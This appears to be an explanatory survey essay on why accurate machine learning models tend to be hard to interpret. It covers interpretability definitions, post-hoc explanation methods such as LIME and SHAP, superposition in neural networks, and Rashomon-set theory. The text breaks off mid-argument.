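# Why accurate machine learning models are hard to interpret, and how human-computer interaction research responds

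## What accuracy, interpretability and explanation mean

Machine learning means building computer programs from data instead of writing their rules by hand. The result is a model, a function that turns inputs, such as a patient's test results or the pixels of a photograph, into a prediction or other output. Lenders use models to score loan applicants, and courts use them to estimate who will reoffend. Many of the most accurate models are hard to interpret because they contain thousands or billions of numbers, and a person can't follow how these turn the inputs into a prediction. Machine learning researchers study whether accurate models have to be hard to interpret, and build methods for explaining those that are. Researchers in human-computer interaction (HCI) study how people use computer systems, and design systems based on what they find. In this area, they study what people do with models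 and explanations.

### Fitting a model and measuring its accuracy

To fit a model, a developer picks a form for the function, with adjustable numbers called parameters, and a loss, which is a formula for how far a prediction falls from the known answer. For a quantity such as a price the usual choice is squared loss, (y − f(x))², where y is the true value and f(x) the prediction. For a yes-or-no outcome it is often the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what really happened, so a confident mistake costs far more than a hesitant one. A training algorithm then adjusts the parameters to bring down the average loss over n past cases:

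(1/n) × [L(y₁, f(x₁)) + … + L(yₙ, f(xₙ))]

No term in this sum depends on whether anyone can understand f. A developer can add one, such as a penalty on the number of inputs, but the standard method doesn't include it. Standard scores don't measure whether people can understand f either. Lipton (2016) points out in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that common evaluation metrics need only the predictions and the correct answers.

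Accuracy means performance on cases that the developer held back from training, because a flexible enough model can do well on its training cases by memorising them. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, describes consulting work for the US Environmental Protection Agency, which wanted to use a compound's mass spectrum (the pattern of fragments it leaves when ions hit it) to tell whether it contained chlorine. The agency had 30,000 compounds of known structure, which Breiman split at random into 25,000 for training and 5,000 for testing. His final model, a decision tree (a branching series of yes-or-no questions), was right 95% of the time both for compounds with chlorine and for those without.

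A random split assumes that future cases will look like past ones. In a project to forecast ozone in Los Angeles, Breiman instead trained a model on five years of weather records and tested it on the next two, which is closer to how a forecast is used. The model raised too many false alarms, and the project failed.

### One loan decision, scored two ways

A generalized additive model (GAM) adds up one curve per input, sometimes with a few extra terms for pairs of inputs. Suppose a lender fits a GAM with three curves to its records of past loans. The inputs in this example are among those the credit-scoring company FICO uses, according to Lipton, but the numbers are invented.

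| Term | Applicant's value | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | | +2.0 |
| Average age of accounts | 6 years | +0.4 |
| Debt ratio | 45% | −0.9 |
| Late payments | 2 | −1.1 |
| Total | | +0.4 |

The points are log-odds, and the formula 1 / (1 + e^−total) turns their total into a probability of repayment, here about 60%. If the lender requires 80%, it refuses the loan. Anyone can redo the sum and see what would have changed the result. If the late-payments curve gives +0.3 for a person with no late payments, the same applicant without late payments would have a total of 1.8 and a probability of 86%, so the lender would approve the loan.

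Now suppose the lender fits boosted trees to the same records. The algorithm grows a small decision tree, then grows a second one to correct the first one's errors, and continues until it has, say, 400 trees, each four questions deep. Scoring the applicant means answering 1,600 questions and adding 400 small numbers. The total might be +0.3, which corresponds to a probability of 57% and again leads to a refusal. The file contains every number in the model, but it is hard to tell from them how much the two late payments affected this applicant's score. The trees contain 6,000 questions in total, and many of them involve late payments. The effect of each one depends on the answers above it in its tree, so the model has no single curve for late payments that someone could look up.

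The trees' complexity may well make them more accurate. If late payments are a worse sign in people with heavy debts, the trees can pick that up, while three separate curves cannot, though adding a term for the two variables together would help. The explainable boosting machine, a widely used modern GAM, combines the two approaches by using boosted trees to learn its curves.

The 400 trees form an opaque model, or black box, meaning that a person can inspect its workings but can't follow them because they are too large or tangled. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, also applies "black box" to models that a company keeps secret. Secrecy is a separate problem, because publishing the model file would end it but would not help the lender understand the 400 trees.

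### Lipton's three senses of interpretability

"Interpretable" has no agreed technical meaning. Lipton separated three things that people have in mind when they call a model transparent.

*Simulatability* means that a person can take a model's inputs and parameters and work through every calculation to the prediction in reasonable time. The three-term GAM and a short decision tree are both simulatable. Simulatability depends more on a model's size than on its type. For a tree, size can mean the whole tree or the path from top to bottom for one case, and a huge tree may still have a short path for any one case.

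*Decomposability* means that each input, parameter and calculation in the model has an intuitive meaning. A GAM with 300 curves fails the first test but can still pass this one, because a reader can study the debt-ratio curve by itself. The inputs must also be readable, so a linear model built on heavily engineered features fails. Readable parts can still mislead. Lipton notes that the weight linking vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity.

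*Algorithmic transparency* concerns the training procedure. Mathematicians can prove that training a linear model arrives at a single best solution. Deep neural networks pass their inputs through many layers of simple units, and Lipton wrote in 2016 that nobody could guarantee in advance that training one would work on a new problem.

A model can be transparent in one sense but not in another, so Lipton rejects the claim that linear models are always more interpretable than neural networks. A deep decision tree or an unwieldy list of rules may be harder to follow than a compact network. The three senses are still in use, though their definitions have changed somewhat. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) limits the depth of its decision trees to keep them simulatable, but calls a model algorithmically transparent if its calculation from input to output is open. The 400 trees would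 meet that definition, which is therefore much weaker than Lipton's.

Researchers who debate whether greater accuracy means less interpretability mostly use "interpretable" in the first two senses, for a model whose own workings a person can read and follow. Rudin adds that the standard varies by field, and that such a model is usually constrained in form, for example to few inputs or to a curve that can only rise. Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, in *A Human-Centered Agenda for Intelligible Machine Learning*, prefer "intelligibility", the older word in HCI, and tie it to whether particular people can understand a system well enough to reach their own goals.

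### Explanations added after training

The other way to make sense of a model is a post-hoc explanation, which is an account of an opaque model's output produced after training, usually with a separate method. Two methods are used much more widely than the rest.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME. LIME makes many altered copies of the case being explained, runs the opaque model on each, and fits a small linear model to the results, giving the most weight to the copies nearest the original. The linear model's coefficients are the explanation, and they hold only for cases close to the original.

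*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which explains a single prediction using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. SHAP starts from the average prediction, reveals the inputs one at a time, records how much each one changes the expected prediction, and averages each input's changes over every possible order. These averages add up exactly to the difference between the average prediction and the one being explained.

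Both methods produce feature attributions, which give each input a number for its contribution to a prediction. For the refused applicant, SHAP might start from an average score of +1.7 and list late payments at −0.9, debt ratio at −0.7 and account age at +0.2, arriving at the trees' +0.3. The GAM's table looks the same but is the model's actual calculation. The SHAP list condenses thousands of branching questions into three numbers for one person, so clearing the late payments would not necessarily raise the score by 0.9.

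The name for what is at stake here is faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what the model actually computes. Ribeiro and colleagues accept that an explanation can seldom be completely faithful unless it describes the whole model, and aim for faithfulness near the one case. (Rudin takes the same gap as a reason to use interpretable models outright when the stakes are high.)

An imperfect explanation can still expose a bad model. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it scored 94% on held-out data. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The held-out posts had the same pattern, so testing on them could not reveal the problem.

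Attributions are one of several kinds of post-hoc explanation. Others highlight regions of an image, point to similar past cases, or describe what would have to change to get a different outcome. Wortman Vaughan and Wallach observe that a person refused a loan may want this last kind of explanation, but that it may be of little use to a data scientist looking for a bug.

### Two cultures, and a defence programme

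The debate over accuracy and understanding is older than these methods. In 2001 Breiman described statistics as split between two cultures. The data modellers, by Breiman's estimate 98% of statisticians, assume that the data come from a process of a known form, such as a linear equation plus noise. They estimate the equation's coefficients and draw conclusions from them. The algorithmic modellers, the other 2%, treat the process as unknown and look for any function that predicts well on a test set. Breiman sided with the algorithmic modellers, because even easily understood conclusions may be wrong if the data model behind them describes the real process poorly.

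Breiman gave single decision trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. He gave random forests, in which many trees vote, an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability. The forest made fewer errors than the single tree on all ten data sets in his comparison, but the size of the improvement varied widely. The error rate fell from 12.4% to 3.4% on letter recognition, but only from 25.3% to 24.2% on diabetes. Breiman concluded that accuracy and simplicity conflict, and advised going for accuracy first and then trying to understand why.

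Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, sharpened the contrast. For Shmueli, to explain is to test a causal theory about the world, and to predict is to give outputs for new cases. The two goals come apart in the arithmetic of error. Under squared loss, the expected error on a new case is the sum of three quantities:

noise in the outcome + bias² + variance

Bias is the error from giving the model the wrong form, and variance is the error from estimating it on a limited sample. A researcher testing a theory wants as little bias as possible, while a forecaster wants the lowest total error and will accept a model known to be wrong if it reduces variance enough to lower that total. "Explanation" in Shmueli's sense concerns how the world works, whereas LIME and SHAP explain how a model works. Even a perfect explanation of a model that uses message headers to identify posts about atheism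 would not teach us anything about atheism. *Breiman's two cultures* (2021) points to mechanistic models, which scientists derive from theory, as a third kind outside the two cultures.

Explaining opaque models became its own field with funding from DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency. Its explainable AI programme, announced in 2016 and launched in May 2017, aimed to produce "more explainable models" without losing much accuracy, and to let users "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" them, according to DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. Gunning and Aha's *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* describes eleven teams building systems and a twelfth studying the psychology of explanation. The plan had three strategies: neural networks that learn more explainable features, interpretable models, and methods that infer an approximate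 explanation from any black-box model. The teams also had to run experiments in which people did tasks with and without explanations.

The programme's best-known chart shows accuracy falling as explainability rises across types of model. Gunning and Aha call it "notional". Rudin objects that it isn't based on data and that its axes have no units, which is a fair complaint about a chart that framed a research programme.

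The programme's plan included interpretable models, but *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) credits it with bringing post-hoc methods into the mainstream while interpretable designs became an afterthought. One of the teams reported in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021) that people formed "fantastically wrong mental models" of AI systems and were hard to talk out of them.

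### The argument in steps

Much of the dispute fits into a short argument:

1. The most accurate models are opaque.
2. People need to understand the models they rely on.
3. So people must either give up some accuracy for a model they can read, or add explanations to an opaque one, or give the model another job, in which its user does not have to take its prediction on trust.

Step 1 can be read as an observation that opaque models happen to be more accurate on today's problems, or as a law that accuracy brings opacity with it. Benchmarks can help test the observation by fitting opaque and interpretable models to the same data and comparing their held-out scores. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (Garouani, Mothe and colleagues, 2025) describes a field still divided on whether the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is the rule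 or uncommon in practice. Benchmarks cannot settle whether the law holds, because an interpretable model that nobody has tried might do better. Mathematics can help by showing when the Rashomon set (all models of a given kind whose error is within a small margin of the best) should contain a simple model. Measurements inside neural networks can also help by showing whether the parts become harder to read as the predictions improve.

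Whether step 2 holds depends on who the people are. US law requires lenders to explain credit decisions, and Wortman Vaughan and Wallach say that financial firms mostly use simple models as a result. They also describe a 1990s model of pneumonia deaths that gave patients with asthma a lower risk, because hospitals had sent such patients straight to intensive care, where they did well. Researchers caught the error because they could read the model's rules. Interviews and field studies can show how often people need this sort of understanding, and for what. Some researchers doubt that the need is general. Lipton remarks that if trust only means confidence that a model will perform well, proven accuracy should be enough. Afroogh and colleagues would have experts check a system's predictions against real outcomes instead of trying to explain them to users. Anyone who accepts that rejects step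 2 and so does not face the choice in step 3.

The three approaches need different tests. Benchmarks measure how many points of accuracy the first one loses. Adding explanations requires both checks of faithfulness and experiments with people, because a faithful explanation may not help anyone decide. The most important outcomes in those experiments are overreliance, which is accepting a model's output when it is wrong, and complementary performance, in which a person and a model together do better than either alone. Whether users like an explanation is a separate measure and a poor substitute for either outcome.

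Lipton illustrates the third way out with a doctoral student who asks an adviser where to submit a paper. If the adviser only names a conference, the student has little to combine with what they already know. A model might instead present evidence or challenge a decision that a person has already made, and trials can compare the resulting decisions with those people make when they get only a prediction. Shmueli suggests that predictive models can also be useful in science, where they may pick up patterns that no theory anticipated and so prompt new hypotheses. The model's opacity matters less there because researchers still have to test each hypothesis in a separate experiment.

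## Arguments that training for accuracy produces models people cannot follow

Several arguments support the idea that making models accurate also makes them opaque. They are based on the problems people bring to machine learning, the limits of human attention, or the way neural networks store what they learn. On closer examination, some support only the weaker claim that developers produce opaque models when nobody asks for anything besides accuracy.

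### Rules that nobody can write down

The textbook chapter *Explainability* opens with the simplest argument. Developers often turn to machine learning exactly when they don't know how to solve a problem with fixed, easy rules. Spelled out, it runs like this:

1. If a programmer could write down a good rule for a task, nobody would need to learn one from data.
2. So developers use machine learning on tasks for which nobody can write down a good rule.
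3. A model that does well on such a task contains a rule that nobody could have written.
4. Nobody can read a rule that nobody could have written.

The first three steps are roughly right for tasks such as speech recognition and translation. For example, almost anyone can recognise a friend's voice on the phone, but nobody can write down how they do it. The fourth step doesn't follow, because people may be able to understand a rule they couldn't have found themselves. Similarly, few people could work out in their heads which two primes multiply to 8,633, but anyone can check that 89 and 97 do.

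*Explainability* itself includes a counterexample. American courts use commercial tools such as COMPAS to estimate whether a person will reoffend. Researchers trained a small scorecard on the same data, rather than writing its rules by hand, and it was about as accurate as the commercial tools. A judge can apply it in seconds because it uses only a person's age at release, their number of prior arrests, and whether any of those was for a misdemeanour. A 26-year-old with three prior arrests, one of them for a misdemeanour, scores one point, which is below the threshold for predicting another arrest. At 23, the same person would be above it.

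The no-rule argument is a better reason to expect opacity in image and speech models, whose inputs mean nothing by themselves, than in models of loan records. Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, observe that experts usually craft the inputs to credit models, such as length of employment. A deep network that starts from pixels has to build its own intermediate quantities, and some of these may match no concept that people have.

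### Two readings of "by design"

A lender's model of 400 boosted trees is opaque by design in the sense that its developers chose a training objective with no term for legibility. That choice doesn't show that every legible model would have predicted less accurately, since a readable model could still have the lowest loss. But training that ignores legibility will rarely produce a tidy model, even if the Rashomon set contains some, because a large model can be tangled in far more ways than it can be tidy.

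Developers can test the stronger reading by adding the missing term. The best-known way of doing so for linear models is the Lasso, which minimises

average loss + λ × (|w₁| + … + |wₚ|)

where the w's are the weights on the p inputs and the developer chooses λ. At λ = 0 this is the ordinary fit. As λ rises, more of the weights become exactly zero, and those inputs drop out of the model. Selbst and Barocas point out that the Lasso's inventor meant it to improve accuracy. Weak relationships in the training data are often accidents of the sample, and a model that ignores them predicts new cases better and is also shorter to read. In terms of the error formula in the previous section, the penalty adds some bias and removes more variance. With so much data that overfitting is no danger, there is little variance to remove, and the penalty can make predictions worse. So even the direction of the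 trade between simplicity and accuracy depends on how much data there is.

Lenders have an incentive to make their credit scoring models legible because US law requires them to give reasons for adverse decisions. To make this easier, many constrain their models so that raising an input can only move the score in one direction. Selbst and Barocas think lenders may have given up some accuracy by keeping their models simple, but don't have a figure for how much.

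### Inputs that matter only in combination

A more mathematical argument starts from the fact that inputs can act together. Take a staircase light with a switch at each end:

| Downstairs switch | Upstairs switch | Light |
|---|---|---|
| Down | Down | Off |
| Up | Down | On |
| Down | Up | On |
| Up | Up | Off |

Logicians call this pattern exclusive-or. If each switch is up half the time, independently of the other, you can work out whether the light is on if you know the positions of both switches, but you can do no better than chance if you know only one.

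A GAM with one curve per input cannot learn this pattern. Suppose its score is g(downstairs) + h(upstairs), and it predicts "on" when the score passes some cut-off. Whatever g and h are,

score(up, up) + score(down, down) = score(up, down) + score(down, up)

because both sides add up the same four numbers. To get the light right, both scores on the right must be above the cut-off and both on the left must not, and then the two sums can't be equal. More data won't help. A decision tree can represent the pattern with three questions, and so can a GAM with an added term for the pair.

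One such term is easy to read, but there could be a great many of them. Thirty inputs form 435 pairs, 4,060 triples, and a little over a billion groups of two or more. At one minute per plot, a person would need more than seven hours to read the pairs and another 68 to read the triples. Triples are also hard to draw, because two inputs and the model's output already take up the three dimensions that people can picture.

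Selbst and Barocas consider it reasonable to expect a model with more variables, and more relationships among them, to be both more accurate and more complex. They are sure of this when the thing being modelled is itself complex. But the counts above are of possible interactions, and only a few may matter in a real problem. Even an interaction among many inputs can have a short description. For example, a light could be wired to 30 switches so that it is on only when an odd number of them are up. That rule fits in one sentence, even though a person who knows the positions of only 29 switches cannot work out whether the light is on.

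The size of real data sets also limits what a model can learn. Thirty yes-or-no inputs allow over a billion cases, and 25,000 training records cover at most 0.0023% of them. No algorithm could learn an arbitrary billion-term function from so few records. Models still predict well on data like this because real relationships are much more regular than an arbitrary function, and regular relationships may also have short descriptions. The number of interactions a model needs for good accuracy therefore depends on the data set and can't be derived from the counting argument.

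### Sarkar's compression argument

Sarkar (2022) argues in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?* that as models grow, an explanation people can absorb has to leave out more and more of what the model computes. Studies of explanation have repeatedly found that too much information overwhelms people, which limits how much an explanation can contain. Models have no such limit, and larger ones have tended to perform better. In the loan example, SHAP reduced 6,000 branching questions to three numbers. If the lender's trees had six million questions, the applicant would still get three numbers. Sarkar allows that a picture can convey more than a sentence for the same effort, but any one form of explanation still has to omit more as the model gets bigger.

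Sarkar adds that people can't read the training data either. Fifty people working eight hours a day would need nearly 300 days to check ImageNet, a widely used collection of 14 million labelled photographs, at 30 seconds an image. For years, the official data set included photographs of real people labelled with slurs. It would take a thousand full-time readers nearly four years to read the text used to train the language model GPT-3, which is about 245 billion words long. Sarkar compares explaining a model without its data to explaining the course of a river from the motion of the water while ignoring the valley.

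Sarkar also compares models to people, who can't observe their own neurons and are unaware of much of what influences them. A model as complex as a brain may likewise not have a satisfactory explanation for everything it does. *Explainability* similarly compares a model to a judge, who could name some of the facts behind a decision but not the exact weight of each, and would probably put together a justification afterwards.

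The comparison with people also weakens the argument, as Sarkar partly concedes. An employee who says "my bus was cancelled" leaves out nearly everything that happened in their head that morning, but still answers the question of why they arrived at ten rather than nine. The proportion of detail an explanation omits is therefore a poor measure of its quality.

Sarkar's own example from physics makes the same objection more precise. A litre of water contains more than 10²⁵ molecules, but the Navier–Stokes equations describe its flow with a few quantities, such as velocity and pressure, and for many purposes that works very well. Sarkar suggests that a network's individual parameters may likewise be the wrong level at which to explain it. If that is right, adding parameters doesn't by itself make explanations worse. The limit on an explanation is the length of the shortest good description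 of the model's behaviour, and the parameter count only sets an upper bound on that length. A network with a million weights that has learned the staircase light still computes "on when the switches differ". Sarkar also cites the lottery ticket hypothesis, according to which a large network probably contains a much smaller one that could match its performance if trained alone.

None of this guarantees that a short description exists. The equations for water work because the motions of single molecules average out, and nobody has shown that the weights of a large network average out in a similar way. Short rules can also produce behaviour that is hard to foresee. Sarkar's example is three bodies moving under gravity. Their equations are brief and complete, but no general formula gives their positions, so a computer has to calculate the motion in small steps. A short approximation of a model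 may also be inaccurate, which is Rudin's objection to post-hoc explanations. The compression argument does show that *complete* explanations of very large models are out of reach, but researchers can only find out whether useful ones are possible by looking for them.

Sarkar's remaining points are about money. Explanations take programmers' time and computing power, cloud companies charge for computing, and Sarkar expects customers to keep choosing cheaper or better-performing models over more explainable ones. These incentives help explain why so many opaque models get built, but they don't show that the models had to be opaque. Sarkar concludes that explanation probably is in a race with model complexity and may never win, but is fairly relaxed about this because most uses of AI have low stakes.

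### More concepts than neurons

Another argument is about how neural networks store concepts. A layer of a network is a row of units called neurons, each of which outputs one number. The network would be easier to read if each neuron stood for one concept, such as a dog's snout or the colour red. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) report that some neurons do work like this, but that such neurons seem rare in large language models. They propose that the cause is superposition, in which a layer stores more concepts than it has neurons.

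*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) works through the smallest possible case, which has one neuron and two concepts. Suppose the concepts are "this text is in French" and "this text mentions a dog". The network adds 1 to the neuron's output for French and subtracts 1 for a dog. It reads the concepts back with ReLU, a standard operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. Applying ReLU to the output recovers French, and applying it to the output with its sign flipped recovers the dog.

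| In French? | Mentions a dog? | Neuron's output | French, as read back | Dog, as read back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0 | No | No |
| Yes | No | +1 | Yes | No |
| No | Yes | −1 | No | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | 0 | No | No |

The network is wrong only in the last row, where both concepts are present. If each concept independently appears in a fraction p of texts, both appear together in p² of them, and the network gets both wrong, so it averages 2p² errors per text. If the neuron is instead reserved for French and the network always answers "no" for dogs, it averages p errors per text. With p at 1%, sharing the neuron gives 0.0002 errors per text, and reserving it gives 0.01, fifty times as many. Sharing is better whenever p is below one half. In this small case, lowering the loss does produce a neuron with two meanings, which is the closest the debate comes to deriving opacity from accuracy.

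Two neurons can represent three concepts. Their outputs are the coordinates of a point on a plane, and the concepts have directions 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). When one concept is present, measuring the point along that concept's direction gives 1, and measuring it along either of the others gives −0.5, which ReLU turns into zero. All three concepts can therefore be read back perfectly if they occur one at a time. But an output of −0.5 from the first neuron could mean either the second concept or the third, so nobody can interpret that neuron by itself. If all three concepts occur at once, their directions cancel to (0, 0), the same point as when no concept is present, so nobody can distinguish the two cases from the outputs.

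Elhage and colleagues showed that training can produce such arrangements without anyone designing them. They trained small networks to compress five concepts of unequal importance into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the concepts were common, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each concept was absent 80% of the time, it stored four of them as two pairs of opposites. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged in a pentagon. Layers in real networks have far more room for this, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

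These are toy networks, and Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear what carries over to real ones. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) partly links superposition to accuracy. Among toy models of equal width, those with stronger superposition had lower loss, and large language models also showed strong superposition. Shi and colleagues caution that the language-model evidence comes from the final stage, where the network turns its internal state into scores for the next word, and does not cover the intermediate layers.

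Even if superposition is everywhere, networks don't have to be opaque. The calculation for French and dogs holds the number of neurons fixed. With a second neuron, the network could give each concept its own and make no errors. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) reports that building networks with one meaning per neuron had proved difficult, and might stay impractical until developers had orders of magnitude more computing power. That is a serious practical obstacle, but it is a tradeoff between legibility and computing power. Some of the extra computation comes from running every neuron for every input. If a network ran only the active neurons, separate neurons for rare concepts could take no more computation than a shared one.

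Neurons can also acquire mixed meanings for reasons that don't improve accuracy. Shi and colleagues describe work showing that a network's random starting weights can put several concepts on the same neuron even when there are enough neurons for all of them. Nobody has measured how much of the mixing in real networks comes from this and how much comes from having too few neurons. In a 2026 experiment they cite, Kong and colleagues split neurons into sparser pieces while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same. On logic tasks, the neurons became less mixed and the networks became more accurate, and the same change improved several kinds of image classifier. Splitting the neurons at random worked nearly as well, so it isn't clear that separating the concepts in a meaningful way is what helped. Still, the result seems to conflict with the idea that accuracy always requires mixed neurons.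 Networks made sparse throughout can test that idea on a larger scale.

A mixed neuron is readable to anyone who knows the code, such as the table above for the French-and-dog neuron. Nobody has such a table for a trained network, so researchers have to estimate the directions from the network's activity, and their results depend heavily on the tool they use. Shi and colleagues show that the best linear readout of the French-and-dog neuron recovers only half of the variation in each concept, however rare the concepts are, while the ReLU readout recovers about 99% when p is 1%. A researcher who tried only the linear readout might wrongly conclude that the network tracked dogs poorly.

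### Secrecy, skill and rules that make no sense

Complaints about black boxes are often about secrecy or a lack of technical skill rather than the size of the model. In *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), the sociologist Jenna Burrell identified three sources of opacity. Companies keep models secret, most people can't read code, and machine learning models can be too large and intricate for even experts to follow. Selbst and Barocas, building on Burrell's list, argue that the first two have little to do with machine learning. A firm can claim a handwritten rulebook as a trade secret, or refuse to publish it in case applicants game it. Most people can't read source code whether or not it contains a learned model.

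Neither problem follows from accuracy. COMPAS is the standard example of a model that people cannot inspect because its owner keeps it private. After the news organisation ProPublica accused it of making different kinds of errors for Black and white defendants, researchers and journalists argued about whether it was fair without being able to examine the model itself. Since the small scorecard predicts about as well as COMPAS, the courts probably gained little accuracy by using a secret model.

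Selbst and Barocas call a model that is too complex to follow "inscrutable". They distinguish this from "nonintuitiveness", where the rule is clear but people can't see why it should hold. For example, one study found that employees who had installed a web browser that didn't come with their computer stayed longer in their jobs. Anyone can follow a rule based on this finding, but it is much harder to say why it works or whether an employer should use it.

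A credit-scoring system from around 1980 scored applicants on how long they had lived at their current address. They got 39 points if they had moved in within the past six months, 30 if they had been there between six months and about a year and a half, and 27 for the next two years. They didn't get 39 again until they had stayed for seven and a half years. A generalized additive model (GAM) would show this whole pattern in a single curve, but readers still wouldn't know why someone who moved last month should score higher than someone who had stayed for two years.

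Strange rules are connected to accuracy because machine learning is valuable partly for finding relationships that people overlook. A developer who allows only the expected relationships gives up whatever accuracy the others would have added. This connection doesn't depend on the model's size. A model with five inputs can be strange but still interpretable, and a penalty on complexity won't make it less strange.

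Being able to read a rule therefore doesn't settle whether it is sound. Anyone who knows how asthma affects breathing could see the error in the pneumonia model. Selbst and Barocas ask what experts would have made of a model that relied on skin cancer instead. The link might have been an accident of the data or a real discovery, and intuition would be little help in deciding which. People can also accept an intuitive explanation too easily. A well-known image classifier told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, and people readily accept the explanation that wolves live in snowy places. While writing about this case, Selbst and Barocas found that they disagreed about which animal had been pictured in the snow, and they suspect that the explanation would have been just as convincing for huskies. For rules like these, they recommend that developers document how they built the model,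 including the options they rejected and their constraints, so that others can judge whether the developers took enough care.

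## Mathematical results on simple models and on explanations

The arguments for opacity leave open the possibility of an accurate model that people can read. Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, has long argued that such a model probably exists for many problems, and has worked with colleagues on theorems about when to expect one. Other theorems identify drawbacks of simplicity, or limits on what anyone can learn from an explanation of an opaque model.

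### Rudin's reply to Breiman

Breiman thought accuracy and simplicity conflict, but he also noticed that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after a 1950 film in which four characters give different accounts of the same crime. For example, in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024), Rudin, Zhong and colleagues found that boosted trees trained on FICO's loan data rely most on an outside risk score, while an additive model that predicts about as well relies most on the number of recent credit inquiries.

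Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, argues that Breiman's two observations generally can't both hold for the same data. If there are many good models and they differ widely, some of them are likely to be simple. In this view, Breiman saw a conflict between simplicity and accuracy because the simple models of his day were poor. For example, the risk of reoffending falls with age and then levels off, and a GAM can fit that curve but a straight line can't. CART, the tree-growing algorithm that Breiman helped invent, chooses its questions by rules of thumb and never optimises the tree as a whole, so it can miss a good tree. Rudin and colleagues report that CART's trees rarely belong to the Rashomon set, whereas a newer algorithm took 8.1 seconds to find a seven-leaf tree for the FICO data that was about as accurate as the opaque models.

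Rudin also has a practical argument. From 2007 she worked on predicting manhole fires and explosions in New York, using records dating back to the 1880s. Boosting did no better than logistic regression, a simple linear method, and the power company's engineers understood the logistic regression well enough to help find problems in the data. In *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), Rudin, Chen and colleagues conclude that interpretability often leads to better accuracy. This is a good reason to build a readable model first, but it doesn't show that the readable model will be more accurate in the end, because a developer can also fit an opaque model to the cleaned data.

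### When some of the good models should be simple

Let F be all models of some kind, such as all decision trees up to a certain depth. Its Rashomon set for a margin θ is

R(θ) = {f in F : error(f) ≤ error(best model in F) + θ}

and its Rashomon ratio is the share of the class that falls in this set:

Rashomon ratio = size of R(θ) / size of F

If the best tree gets 28% of cases wrong and θ is one percentage point, R(θ) contains every tree that gets at most 29% wrong. For a class with infinitely many models, "size" means volume rather than a count.

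Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, begin with an artificial case in which the simple models are a random sample of the whole class. Suppose the class has 100,000 models, of which 1% are good and 526 are simple. The chance that none of the simple ones is good is about 0.99⁵²⁶, or 0.5%. If only 0.1% of the models are good, it takes 5,156 simple ones to get the same odds. When at least one simple model is good, the lowest training error among the simple models is, with probability at least 1 − ε, no more than

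lowest true error in the whole class + θ + b√(ln(1/ε) / 2n)

where n is the number of training cases and b is the largest possible loss. With 25,000 cases, b = 1 and ε = 0.5%, the last term is about one percentage point. A small class also leaves little room for overfitting, so the simple model should do nearly as well on new cases.

The theorem has two large gaps. First, the simple models used in practice aren't a random sample of the larger class, and all the five-leaf trees might lie in a part of that class where no model predicts well. Second, in the theorem, "simple" means only that a model belongs to a smaller class, so a random sample of 526 neural networks would qualify even if people couldn't interpret any of them.

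A later theorem in the same paper replaces the random-sample assumption with two others. The first is that every good model has a simple model within some distance δ. The second is that the loss is smooth, so that two models at distance δ differ in loss by at most K × δ for some constant K. For example, if the Rashomon set has room for four separate balls of radius δ, each ball contains a simple model, so the set contains at least four simple models.

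This conclusion rests largely on the assumption that simple models lie close to complex ones. If the best model has a simple neighbour within δ, that neighbour's loss is at most Kδ higher, whatever the size of the Rashomon set. Rudin and colleagues think the assumption is reasonable for trees, partly because any set of boosted trees is equivalent to a single deeper tree. But joining the lender's 400 trees end to end could give a tree with 1,600 questions in a row.

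Approximation theory provides some general guarantees, but they weaken quickly as the number of inputs grows. A model made of N flat pieces, like the leaves of a tree, can approximate a reasonably smooth function of d inputs with an error of at most a constant times N^(−1/d). With ten inputs, halving that bound requires 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as many pieces. Some functions can't be approximated closely by any simple model of the chosen kind. For example, a GAM with one curve per input always gets at least one of the staircase light's four switch positions wrong.

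Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that most of their conditions are hard to verify for real data and methods. They suggest searching for a simple model if several very different algorithms score about the same without overfitting, since this may indicate a large Rashomon set.

### How noise favours simpler models

Rashomon sets seem to be large for many tables of data about people. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) attributes this to noise in the outcomes. For example, whether someone reoffends within two years depends partly on chance events, such as finding a job.

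A small calculation shows how noise can bring models closer together. Take one model that is wrong on 10% of cases and another that is wrong on 15%, and then flip each correct answer with probability 20%. Their error rates become

0.10 × 0.8 + 0.90 × 0.2 = 26%

0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2 = 29%

The gap has shrunk from five points to three. With a margin of three points, the weaker model now belongs to the Rashomon set.

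Semenova and colleagues add an argument about how analysts respond to noise:

1. Random flips increase the variance of a model's loss. For the better model above, it rises from 0.09 to 0.19.
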